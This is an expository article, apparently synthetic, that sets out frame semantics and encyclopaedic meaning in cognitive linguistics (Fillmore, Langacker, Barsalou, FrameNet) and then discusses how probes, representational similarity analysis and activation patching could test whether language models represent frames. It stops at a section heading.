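# Do language models represent concepts as frames? Encyclopaedic meaning in cognitive linguistics and in model internals

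## Frames and encyclopaedic meaning in cognitive linguistics

Cognitive linguistics is a family of approaches to language, dating from the 1970s, that explains grammar and word meaning through general human thought and experience rather than a separate faculty of language. One of its central claims is the encyclopaedic view of meaning, which holds that a word's meaning draws on everything its speakers know about what it refers to, with no sharp line between the word's definition and knowledge of the world. The American linguist Charles Fillmore used the term "frame" for a structured body of background knowledge about a kind of situation or thing, with parts and relations among them. For example, anyone who understands "sell" knows that a sale involves a buyer, a seller, goods and money, and that the buyer ends up with the goods and the seller with the money.

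Fillmore was describing people, but language models, which learn to predict text from enormous quantities of writing, also use "sell" without difficulty. Researchers have therefore begun to look inside these models for something like a frame. What they should look for depends on the theory of frames, which several linguists and psychologists developed in parallel and which is less uniform than the single term suggests.

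### Fillmore's commercial transaction

In *Frame Semantics*, Fillmore (1982) defined a frame as any system of concepts related so that understanding one requires understanding the whole structure. When a speaker introduces one of the concepts into a conversation, the others become available too.

Fillmore came to this idea through a problem in grammar. Linguists had borrowed a notation from logic that lists a verb's participants in order, so a verb relating three things appears as P(a, b, c). As Fillmore recalled in a 2012 retrospective for the journal *Computational Linguistics*, a position in such a list has no meaning of its own. "Chuck bought a car from Jerry" and "Jerry sold a car to Chuck" can report the same event, yet Chuck comes first in one list and third in the other. Fillmore first tried to solve this in 1968 with a finite, universal set of roles, such as Agent, Instrument and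 Object, from which a linguist could assemble the pattern of any verb. The verb "replace" was hard to describe this way. Suppose someone today replaces a bicycle that a thief took a year ago. The stolen bicycle is the grammatical object of the verb, but it plays no part in today's events, although its loss is what makes today's purchase a replacement. Fillmore therefore decided that linguists should describe the kind of situation first and derive the roles from it.

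His standard example is the commercial transaction, which has four participant roles, or slots that the people and things in a particular sale fill. *What is Frame Semantics?*, an overview from the FrameNet project, defines the Buyer as the person who surrenders money in exchange for goods and the Seller as the person who surrenders goods in exchange for money. The Goods may be services, and Money is an artefact that a culture sets aside for exchange. Each definition depends on the others, and all four rely on more general ideas of possession, its transfer from one person to another, and an exchange whose result both parties accept. Some words require finer distinctions. Defining "price" requires a ratio, such as two dollars an ounce, and defining "change" requires the difference between what the Buyer hands over and what the Seller asks.

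Whatever occupies a role in a given sentence is its filler. In "Carla bought the computer from Sally for $100", Carla fills the Buyer role, the computer the Goods role, Sally the Seller role and $100 the Money role. The verb "bought" evokes the frame, which is to say that it calls up the whole of it, and "sell", "pay" and "cost" evoke the same one. They differ in what they profile, the part of the frame that a word singles out. The grammar of each verb follows suit. The textbook chapter *The encyclopaedic view of meaning* gives the usual patterns, adapted from work by Fillmore and the lexicographer Sue Atkins:

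| Verb | Buyer | Seller | Goods | Money | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| buy | subject | optional, after "from" | object | optional, after "for" | John bought the car from the salesperson for £10,000 |
| sell | optional, after "to" | subject | object | optional, after "for" | Susan sold the car to John for £10,000 |
| pay | subject | optional, as object or after "to" | optional, after "for" | object | John paid Susan £10,000 for the car |
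| spend | subject | no place | optional, after "on" | object | John spent £10,000 on the car |
| cost | optional, as object | no place | subject | object | The car cost John £10,000 |

According to Petruck's 1996 handbook article *Frame Semantics*, which shares its title with Fillmore's paper, "buy" foregrounds the Buyer and the Goods and leaves the Seller and the Money in the background. "Sell" foregrounds the Seller and the Goods. "Pay" foregrounds the Buyer, the Money and the Seller and leaves the Goods in the background. "Cost" differs from the other three verbs because it has no agent. Its subject is the Goods, its object is the Money, and it has no place for the Seller.

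Speakers can check the consequences of these differences. "John paid the car" is not English, because "pay" does not take the Goods as its object. "John bought the salesperson" is acceptable only if the hearer takes the salesperson to be the Goods, as in a slave trade. With a shared frame, one description of a sale accounts for the behaviour of a whole family of verbs, though a linguist could also list such facts verb by verb without one.

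Frames also account for what readers infer without being told. From "I paid five pounds" they gather that somebody received the money and that the speaker got something for it, though the sentence mentions neither. Nouns work in the same way. "Alimony" names a sum of money, but a hearer who understands the word knows that two people were married, that they have divorced, and that one now pays the other at regular intervals. Readers can also draw on knowledge that isn't tied to any one word in the sentence. In Petruck's example, Julia will open her presents after blowing out the candles and eating some cake. Readers from the right culture see a birthday party, which the sentence never mentions. Fillmore says that an interpreter invokes a frame when bringing it to a text in this way, whereas a word or phrase evokes a frame when it has a conventional tie to it. The two are not always easy to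 tell apart in practice.

Word choice can also determine how a sentence presents a situation, which cognitive linguists call its construal. "On land" and "on the ground" can describe the same surface, but a traveller who spends a few hours "on land" has interrupted a sea voyage, while one "on the ground" has interrupted a flight. Similarly, a person who parts with little money can be called "stingy" against a background of giving and sharing, or "thrifty" against one of managing resources well.

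In his 1982 paper, Fillmore described his remarks as a set of warnings about the problems a theory would face, and called them "pre-formal" as opposed to anti-formal. This matters for testing the idea on a machine, because he gives no unit for measuring how "available" a concept is and does not specify how strongly, or how soon, the mention of a buyer should bring a seller to mind.

### Profile, base and the centrality of knowledge

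Ronald Langacker, who developed Cognitive Grammar, described the same arrangement with examples from geometry. A radius is a line, but nobody can recognise a line as a radius without the circle. The word "radius" profiles the line, and the circle is its base, the background needed to make sense of the profile. The same circle is the base for "arc", "diameter" and "circumference", much as one kind of sale is the background for "buy" and "cost". Langacker held that a word's meaning combines profile and base, and *What is Frame Semantics?* treats the relation between a word and its frame as very similar.

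A base usually has a base of its own. Understanding "knuckle" requires the concept of a hand, which requires the concept of an arm, which requires the concept of a body, which requires the concept of space. Langacker stops at space because he thinks it comes from sight, touch and movement rather than from other concepts. Image schemas, which are recurrent bodily patterns such as being inside a container, are close to this bottom level. Understanding most words also requires several bodies of knowledge at once. For example, "bird" involves a shape, a physical body, flying and eating, and a life cycle from egg to death.

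Some of the knowledge a word evokes must be more central to its meaning than the rest. Langacker proposed four gradients of centrality, which *The encyclopaedic view of meaning* illustrates with the example of a banana.

Knowledge is conventional to the degree that a community shares it. Many people know that bananas make a snack between meals, but only you know that this morning's banana gave you indigestion. Knowledge is generic to the degree that it applies to the whole kind, such as the fact that yellow bananas taste better than green ones, and specific when it concerns a single banana. It is intrinsic when it involves nothing outside the thing. A banana's curved shape is intrinsic, while painters' habit of putting bananas in bowls is extrinsic. Knowledge is characteristic to the degree that it distinguishes the kind from others. Yellow is more characteristic of bananas than red is of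 tomatoes, since shops sell more kinds of red fruit than yellow, and being edible is hardly characteristic of bananas at all.

The gradients overlap, but the same piece of knowledge can rank high on one and low on another. The fact that bananas contain potassium is intrinsic and generic, but many people do not know it. John F. Kennedy's short time in office is specific to one president but widely known. Knowledge that ranks high on all four gradients, such as a banana's curved shape, is central to the word. The fact that one man once found a maggot in a banana ranks low on all four. The scheme is less useful between these extremes because it has no rule for weighing one gradient against another.

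Context then changes the order again. In "the footballer headed the ball", the footballer uses his forehead, and in "the footballer kicked the ball", he uses a foot, although both sentences have the same subject. Langacker calls the part that matters in a given sentence the active zone. The idea explains how "this red pen isn't red" can sensibly describe a pen with a red barrel and blue ink. On this view, a word has a meaning potential rather than a fixed meaning, and the sentence determines which part of that potential is used.

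### Bachelors, and backgrounds that do not fit

In what Fillmore called a checklist theory, a word applies to a thing when the thing meets every condition on a list. Fillmore (1975), in *An alternative to checklist theories of meaning*, proposed using frames and prototypes, or typical cases, instead. The word "breakfast" shows why he wanted both. The typical breakfast comes after a night's sleep, early in the day, and has its own menu. Petruck points out that speakers of American English will still use the word for eggs and toast at two in the afternoon after a long sleep, for the same food at seven in the morning after a night without sleep, and for a peanut butter sandwich at seven in the morning after a normal night. Each case lacks one of the conditions, so none of them is necessary for a meal to be called breakfast.

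The most famous case is the word "bachelor", defined as an unmarried adult man. The Pope meets this definition, but calling him a bachelor is odd. In *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987), George Lakoff took up Fillmore's discussion and explained the oddity through an idealized cognitive model. This is a simplified picture of how some part of the world works, closely related to a frame, and people reason with it even where the world is more complicated. The model behind "bachelor" contains a society with marriage between one man and one woman and an age at which people usually marry. It leaves out priests under a vow of celibacy and couples who live together for decades without marrying. The definition works within the model, but the Pope's circumstances fit the model badly.

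Lakoff's account attributes the vagueness of "bachelor" to the word's background assumptions. The definition can be strict, and the word can still apply better to some men than to others, because the assumptions match their lives to different degrees. A defender of strict definitions may reply that the Pope is a bachelor and that calling him one is strange only because marriage is out of the question for him. The example alone does not refute this reply, but the defender must still explain the strangeness using the same facts about priests and marriage that Lakoff put into his model.

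### Barsalou's attributes, and what context brings to mind

Fillmore and Langacker described what knowledge a word requires. In papers from 1992, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou described in more detail how that knowledge is structured. His frames consist of attributes and values. An attribute is a concept that describes one aspect of a category's members, such as the engine, fuel, driver or transmission of a car. A value is a more specific kind of an attribute, so petrol and diesel are values of fuel, and manual and automatic are values of transmission. A value can also be an attribute with its own values, as petrol can be leaded or unleaded. Frames can therefore contain other frames.

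Relations connect the attributes in a frame. In most cars, the driver controls the speed of the engine, whoever the driver is and however many cylinders the engine has. Barsalou calls a relation that holds across nearly all examples in this way a structural invariant. A bare list of a car's properties would leave it out. He also added constraints, which make the value of one attribute on a particular occasion depend on the value of another. In a frame for travel, a faster means of transport makes for a shorter journey over the same distance, so specifying the speed narrows the possible durations.

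Ten years earlier, Barsalou had tested how much of such knowledge comes to mind when a person reads a word. In *Context-independent and context-dependent information in concepts* (1982), people read a sentence containing a noun and then decided, as fast as they could, whether the thing it named had a certain property. For some properties, the sentence made no difference. People were equally quick to confirm that a skunk smells whether or not the sentence had anything to do with smell. But they were quicker to confirm that a basketball floats when the sentence made floating relevant, for example by describing a use for the ball in water. In a second experiment, on judgements of similarity, context again mattered for properties that come to mind less readily.

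The result falls between the theory that a word always activates everything its reader knows about the thing and the theory that context alone determines what is activated. It also qualifies Fillmore's definition, because if floating comes to mind only in a fitting context, the word does not make everything a speaker knows about basketballs available. Floating might not be part of the basketball frame at all, but the frame would then cover much less than a speaker's encyclopaedic knowledge. Later work has given context more weight. Truman and Kutas (2024) cite a growing number of neurocognitive publications suggesting that human concepts vary with context and task, whereas many classical models treated them as stable.

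### FrameNet, and relatives in artificial intelligence

Similar ideas existed in artificial intelligence from the start. In 1975 Marvin Minsky used "frame" for a data structure that represents a stereotyped situation, and Roger Schank and Robert Abelson used "script" for knowledge of a typical sequence of events, such as a visit to a restaurant. Fillmore accepted both as part of what he meant by "frame". He got a practical idea from visiting Schank's laboratory at Yale, where a program read newspaper reports of traffic accidents with a ready-made checklist of things to find (the drivers, the vehicles, the injuries). Fillmore wondered whether the words of a text could supply the checklist, so that "revenge" would start a search for an offender, an injured party, an avenger and a punishment.

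This work led to FrameNet, the lexical database that Fillmore and his colleagues built at Berkeley. It lists English frames, their participant roles (which FrameNet calls frame elements) and the words that evoke them, with example sentences in which annotators have marked the roles. In 2012 it held about 1,200 frames and 13,000 evoking words and phrases. Fillmore explains it with the frame Compliance, which covers acts and states of affairs that somebody is responsible for and that follow or break a rule. Its roles are the Protagonist, the Act, the State of Affairs and the Norm. Different roles can be the subject of a sentence. The subject is the Protagonist in "You have broken the rules", but a State of Affairs in a sentence saying that the wiring in a room violates the building code.

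The words that evoke the Compliance frame include "comply", "obey", "adhere", "lawless", "breach" and "flout". Unlike a list of synonyms, the frame includes opposites, because a person needs the same knowledge of rules to understand "obey" and "flout". A word with several senses can evoke several frames. For example, "adhere" also evokes the Attaching frame, as does "glue".

Relations link FrameNet's frames in a network. Compliance inherits from Satisfying, a more general frame that also covers fulfilling desires and ambitions. In Compliance, the thing satisfied is limited to a rule, law or established practice. The relations also link roles, so the Buyer in the frame for buying is the Agent in the frame for transfer. FrameNet gives buying and selling separate frames and connects them through more general ones, whereas Fillmore's essays treat them as two views of one frame. A researcher who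 uses FrameNet labels as the right answers will therefore count "buy" and "sell" as belonging to different frames.

An entry also contains much less than an encyclopaedia, as *What is Frame Semantics?* acknowledges. A description of the commercial transaction can refer to money without explaining coinage or the institutions behind a currency, because its users already know what money is for. This is a sensible way to write a lexicon, but it means that a model could reproduce every label in FrameNet and still lack most of what the encyclopaedic view ascribes to speakers.

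### The dispute with the dictionary view

Most formal linguists of the 1960s and 1970s separated word meaning from knowledge of the world, a distinction that cognitive linguists reject. On this dictionary view, the mind has a lexicon that contains only the definition of each word. Componential analysis, one version of the view, builds definitions from reusable parts. It defines "bachelor" as male, adult and not married, and "wife" as not male, adult and married. It treats the idea that bachelors have untidy flats as a stereotype and leaves it to pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context.

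The view explains why "this bachelor is married" sounds like a contradiction while "this bachelor is tidy" is simply informative, and it gives a theory of sentences definite word meanings to combine. The best argument for it is that a theory of meaning would otherwise have to contain everything that speakers know. Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor, in *The Structure of a Semantic Theory* (1963), compared a shop that sells alligator shoes with one that sells horse shoes. People can tell only from knowledge of the world that the first kind is made from alligators and the second is made for horses. If that knowledge is part of the words' meaning, then any fact could be part of a word's meaning too, because someone can devise a sentence whose interpretation depends on it. Katz and Fodor concluded that semantics must exclude such facts if it is to be a science.

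Cognitive linguists reply that nobody has found a principled line between a word's definition and background knowledge. "Bucket" and "pail" would both be defined as a cylindrical vessel with a handle for carrying water. Yet *The encyclopaedic view of meaning* observes that, for speakers who have both words, a pail is wooden or metal and never plastic, and a child on the beach has a bucket and spade, not a pail and spade. Any decision about whether the definition should include the material looks arbitrary. Definitions also depend on the background knowledge they were supposed to exclude. Nobody can explain "aorta" without mentioning the circulation of the blood, and the Collins dictionary entry for the psychoanalytic "ego", which *Lexicography and Ethnographic Semantics* discusses, refers to the id and the superego and carries a label that identifies the theory. A safe beach is unlikely to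 be harmed by developers, whereas a safe child's spade is unlikely to cause harm, so a single entry for "safe" would have to leave that difference to context.

In response to the objection about size, cognitive linguists argue that encyclopaedic knowledge is structured, because the knowledge a word gives access to varies in how central it is to the word's meaning. They also accept that words have fairly stable conventional meanings, which speakers abstract from many occasions of use, and deny only that these meanings are stored separately from other knowledge.

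The encyclopaedic view seems right that no clear border separates a word's definition from other knowledge. What people know about bananas ranges gradually from the definition to the anecdote about the maggot, with no obvious place for the boundary that the dictionary view needs. The encyclopaedic view is less convincing about how much a word's meaning includes. Katz and Fodor worried that there would be no limit, and the gradients do not determine where an account of "banana" may stop. Barsalou's skunk example partly supports both views. A word does appear to activate some core knowledge in any context, as the dictionary view holds, but the core for "skunk" includes a bad smell, which is not part of anyone's definition. Barsalou attributes this to how often the smell matters to people who meet a skunk.

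### From a word to a hidden state

Software first cuts a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. At this point "computer" has the same vector in every sentence. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to a token's vector, and a further network then adjusts each vector separately. In most current models, attention adds information only from tokens to the left. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. In "Carla bought the computer", the hidden state for "computer" can therefore contain information about Carla and the buying, and it will differ from the one in "Carla dropped the computer". In models that use only tokens to the left, the hidden state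 for "bought" cannot contain information from "computer", which comes later in the sentence. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the final layer to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

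## What would count as a frame inside a language model

Linguists developed frame theory without hidden states in mind, so before researchers can test it on a model, they have to work out how the hidden states should behave if the model has frames. The claims of Fillmore, Langacker and Barsalou lead to seven predictions, some of which are much easier to meet than others.

### Seven predictions

1. Words that evoke the same frame have something in common in their hidden states that other words lack, and a word that can evoke two frames has a different hidden state in each. For example, "bake", "boil" and "simmer" all evoke the Apply heat frame, which Ruppenhofer, Ellsworth and colleagues (2016) describe in *FrameNet II* and whose roles include a Cook, some Food and a Heating Instrument. "Adhere", which evokes both Compliance and Attaching, should have one kind of hidden state with "rules"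 and another with "wallpaper". What the words share may also be several things at once. *Buying and Selling in Word Grammar* argues that verbs such as "buy" and "sell" draw on frames for trading, using, giving and getting as well as the commercial transaction.

2. Participant roles can be recovered whatever the word order and the filler. Carla is the Buyer in "Carla bought the computer from Sally" and in "Sally sold the computer to Carla". Something in the hidden states should mark the Buyer in both, and it should still be there when the Buyer is a museum. Since attention in most current models adds information only from the left, researchers have to look for it late in the sentence.

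3. Changing one value shifts what the model expects of the others. This is Barsalou's idea of constraints. If a traveller walks from Paris to Rome instead of flying, "weeks" should become more probable as the duration and "hours" less. Values with no connection to speed, such as the traveller's name, should stay as they were.

4. Context decides which knowledge is active. Barsalou's experiments suggest a sharper version. The information that a basketball floats should be stronger in a sentence about a lake than in one about a gym, but the information that a skunk smells should be about equally strong everywhere. A model in which all knowledge shifted with context would fit only half of his result.

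5. "Buy" and "sell" share a frame but differ in profile. Framester's *Commerce_buy*, an online copy of the FrameNet entry, describes the transaction from the Buyer's perspective. The hidden states of the two verbs should therefore have a common part and another part that brings one participant forward.

6. Frames are related to one another. Since Compliance inherits from Satisfying in FrameNet, whatever marks words of the Satisfying frame should also be present in "obey" and "comply", along with something narrower. The relation runs in one direction only, because not every case of satisfying something is a case of following a rule.

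7. The model uses this structure in producing its output. If the hidden states mark Carla as the Buyer, changing the mark to Sally should change how the model completes "so the computer now belongs to". Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, apply a similar standard to neural activity in general. They count a pattern as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the information from it and if intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way.

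### Topical association

A model could meet several of these predictions without having any frames. In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris suggested that words in similar contexts tend to have related meanings, an idea now called the distributional hypothesis. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces its influence on programs such as Word2Vec (2013), which learned a single fixed vector for each word from the words around it, regardless of their order. "Buy", "price" and "shop" get similar vectors in such a program because they occur in the same kinds of text.

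The rival hypothesis is that a language model's hidden states contain only this sort of topical association. They would then encode that a sentence is about trade, but not who pays and who receives the money.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a tiny model gives every word two numbers, the first high for words common in texts about trade and the second high for words common in texts about food. The usual way to compare two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

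cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If "buy" is (3, 1) and "sell" is (4, 0), the products add up to 12, the lengths are about 3.16 and 4, and the cosine is 12 / 12.65, or 0.95. The full set looks like this:

| | buy | sell | pay | fry | boil |
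|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| buy (3, 1) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| sell (4, 0) | 0.95 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.32 |
| pay (2, 1) | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| fry (0, 2) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.95 |
| boil (1, 3) | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1 |

Every pair of words from the same frame has a cosine similarity of at least 0.89, and no pair from different frames exceeds 0.71. By this measure, words that evoke the same frame share something, as prediction 1 requires.

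Suppose that "Carla" has the vector (0, 1), "Sally" has the vector (1, 1), and the hidden state at the full stop is the sum of the vectors for the words before it. The sum for "Carla pays Sally" is (0, 1) + (2, 1) + (1, 1) = (3, 3), and the sum for "Sally pays Carla" is also (3, 3). Carla and Sally have swapped the roles of Buyer and Seller, but the two hidden states are identical, so no method could recover the roles from them and Prediction 2 fails.

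Adding a third number would repair the model. It could be 0.1 when Carla is the Buyer and −0.1 when Sally is, giving (3, 3, 0.1) and (3, 3, −0.1). But it would count as marking the Buyer only if it were also 0.1 after "Sally sells to Carla", where Carla comes last.

Topical association alone does not adequately describe current models, which are plainly sensitive to word order. Millière reviews extensive evidence that they track grammatical structure. A more serious alternative to frames is therefore that a model represents both the topic of a sentence, such as trade, and which noun is the subject. In active sentences with "buy", the subject is always the Buyer, so someone testing only these sentences could mistake a representation of the subject for one of the Buyer. Including sentences with "sell", whose subject is the Seller, makes it possible to tell the two apart.

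Topical association explains some of the other predictions in part, so a test has to be designed to rule it out:

| Prediction | What topical association would produce | What would point to a frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared frame | Similar vectors for words on one topic, and different ones for "adhere" beside "rules" and "wallpaper" | "Fry" is closer to "boil" than to "eat", which is also about food |
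| 2. Roles | Nothing | The Buyer can be recovered when the same words swap roles |
| 3. Linked values | "Flew" makes "hours" likelier, because they often occur together | The duration follows the speed of an invented vehicle |
| 4. Context | "Lake" brings floating to mind | Floating stays weak when the lake has dried up |
| 5. Profile | Small differences between "buy" and "sell", from the texts each appears in | A similar difference separates "borrow" and "lend" |
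| 6. Relations | Related frames lie close together | The direction of inheritance can be recovered |
| 7. Use | The topic affects the next word | Changing the role changes who ends up with the goods |

### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off hidden states. They run labelled sentences through the model, record the hidden states, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the simplest kind, the linear probe, as

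p = softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the hidden state, A is a table of weights with one row for each label, and b contains one offset for each label. Multiplying h by a row number by number, adding up the products and then adding the offset gives that label a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

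In the repaired toy model, a probe could use the row (0, 0, 20) for "Carla is the Buyer" and (0, 0, −20) for "Sally is the Buyer", with offsets of zero. The hidden state (3, 3, 0.1) gives scores of 2 and −2, so the probe assigns Carla a probability of 0.98.

Probes can test whether frames and roles are present in the hidden states, and whether "buy" and "sell" differ as their profiles require. They can also test how context changes what is available, and whether a probe for a general frame works on a more specific one that inherits from it. The choice of test sentences matters a great deal. If researchers train a probe on "buy" sentences with human buyers and test it on "sell" sentences in which a museum is the Buyer, it cannot identify the Buyer by subject position or from a list of familiar names. Probing alone does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Millière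 cites work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed information such as parts of speech from a model's hidden states and found that information a probe can read easily does not always have much effect on the output.

A probe can also learn the task itself, in which case a high score is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the hidden states preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map "walk" to "verb" without using any grammatical information. Similarly, a probe could learn to map "buy" to the label Commerce_buy even if the hidden state only identified the word.

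Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps in every sentence, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which label. They then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech labels. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones right, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units got about as many of the real labels right (97.3%), but it also got 92.8% of the random ones right, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the extra layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

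The choice of measure can also change conclusions about where information is located in a model. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the probes on the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of models, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property. The toy vectors show that a model can pass this test without representing frames. A linear probe can sort all five verbs into trade and cooking. If the random labels happen to separate "buy" from the other four verbs, the probe gets at most four of the five right, because the vector for "buy" lies on the straight line between those for "sell" and "boil". The selectivity is then 20 points, even though the model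 represents only topics.

The random labels themselves pose a further problem. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that obtains labels by prompting a model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method tested, but other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due entirely to the probe. This objection seems fair, because hidden states carry information about which word they belong to, so some of the success is due to the model.

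For frames, it makes more sense to design the control around the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gave every position a fixed random label, and the other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control. Researchers could test a probe for Buyers the same way, with "subject" and "object" in place of the positions.

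### Cosines and representational similarity

Comparing hidden states directly avoids training a classifier. Representational similarity analysis extends the comparison from single pairs to whole sets of items. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe a system by a table of the distances between its responses to every pair of items. To find out whether two systems treat the same pairs as alike, researchers compare their tables:

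D(i, j) = 1 − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

similarity of A and B = rank correlation between D_A and D_B, over all pairs of items

A rank correlation is 1 when both systems order the pairs in the same way, from most to least alike, and close to 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The systems can have different numbers of dimensions, or consist of human ratings instead of vectors. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens this to comparing the street plans of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo despite their difference in size. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used the method to compare brain recordings with an image-recognition network, using 24 objects, which make 276 pairs.

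The five toy verbs make ten pairs. If the second table contains 0 for pairs from the same frame and 1 for pairs from different frames, its rank correlation with the toy distances is 0.86. This correlation is high even though the model does not represent who paid whom.

The method is best suited to shared frames and the effects of context. It can also find related frames, but it can't show which one inherits from the other, because the distance between Compliance and Satisfying is the same in both directions. Testing roles requires some sentences that share roles but not words, and others that share words but not roles. Otherwise, similarity may only reflect surface form. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that inputs that resemble each other produce similar hidden states even in networks with random weights, so two networks that do entirely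 different things can appear alike. "Carla paid Sally" and "Sally paid Carla" share every word, and an untrained model would probably produce similar hidden states for them.

A few of the numbers in each vector can also dominate the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined four language models from 2018 and 2019, whose vectors had 768 numbers each. In two layers of XLNet, one of the four, a single number accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine between random words. When they removed one number in XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained less than 3% of the variation in the old ones. They also set each number to zero in turn, and found that the numbers that dominated the cosine were not the ones that affected the models' predictions most. Standardising each number (subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation) brought the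 cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity.

Standardising cannot solve a related problem that Lampinen and colleagues describe. In their example, a small network learned to report an easy property of its input and a hard one, both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for more than half of the variation in its hidden states and the hard one for only about 5%. By representational similarity, the network looked much like one that had learned only the easy property. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, includes pairs of networks that both compute whether a sum is odd or even but look less like each other than like a network that computes only simple properties.

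Roles may be hard in this sense because they depend on the verb and the word order together, whereas topic can be identified from single words. In the repaired toy model, the hidden states for the two sentences about paying have a cosine similarity of 0.999, yet a probe easily distinguishes them. A low score for roles in a similarity analysis is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent them.

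### Activation patching

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information. The most common method, activation patching, takes three runs, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) explain in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In the clean run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its hidden states. In the corrupted run, it completes "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, it completes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one hidden state, or the output of one component, with the version from the clean run. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the replaced part matters for the answer.

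To measure the effect, Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between the logits of the two answers, which are their scores before the model turns them into probabilities:

LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome")

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. For a sale, the clean prompt could be "Carla bought the computer from Sally, so the computer now belongs to" and the corrupted prompt could be "Carla sold the computer to Sally, so the computer now belongs to". If the logit of "Carla" minus the logit of "Sally" is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8.

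The topic and the order of the names are the same in both prompts, so neither can explain such a result. But a hidden state near the end of the computation may contain little more than the answer "Carla", and copying it would then reveal nothing about roles. A better test takes the hidden state from "Omar bought the horse from Lena". If that state carries the role and not the name, the patched model should answer "Carla", not "Omar". Patching can show whether the model uses its roles, and it can also test the links between values. For instance, one can replace the means of transport and measure how the expected duration changes.

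The results depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods, replacing the key words and adding random noise to those words' vectors. They used both to look for the layers where GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, recalls facts. Adding noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, while replacing the words gave a much weaker one. Across settings, the peak with noise was two to five times as high. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never enters in normal use, so they recommend replacing words.

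Patching can have the same effect. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain this with geometry. Suppose all natural hidden states lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the origin. They also tested three common methods on real models, and all three moved hidden states away from the natural ones.

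Such a shift is often harmless because it may not affect later layers, but Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which it is misleading. The network assigns an input to class A when the sum of three units is above zero. Class A inputs always activate the first or second unit, while class B inputs activate none. They then add the average difference between the two classes to the class B inputs. The network now classifies them all as A, which seems to show how it recognises class A. For one of these inputs, however, the result comes from the third unit, which no natural input activates. An experiment that turned Sellers into Buyers could succeed in the same misleading way.

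Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how far their patches move hidden states from natural ones. They also advise repeating patches in different contexts, since a patch that seems harmless in one context can change the model's answer in another. Copying a whole hidden state from a real sentence avoids mixing numbers from two states, but the copied state still sits among states from a different sentence. A patch that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the model may hold other copies of the same information that the patch left intact.

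## Behavioural tests: naming frames and filling in what is unsaid

The simplest way to look for a frame in a model is to ask it questions that depend on one. Researchers have asked models to interpret sentences that leave much unsaid, to name the frame a word evokes, and to find the words that fill that frame's roles. Strong models make almost no mistakes when interpreting such sentences, but considerably more when they have to answer in FrameNet's terms.

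### Two ways to leave a bank

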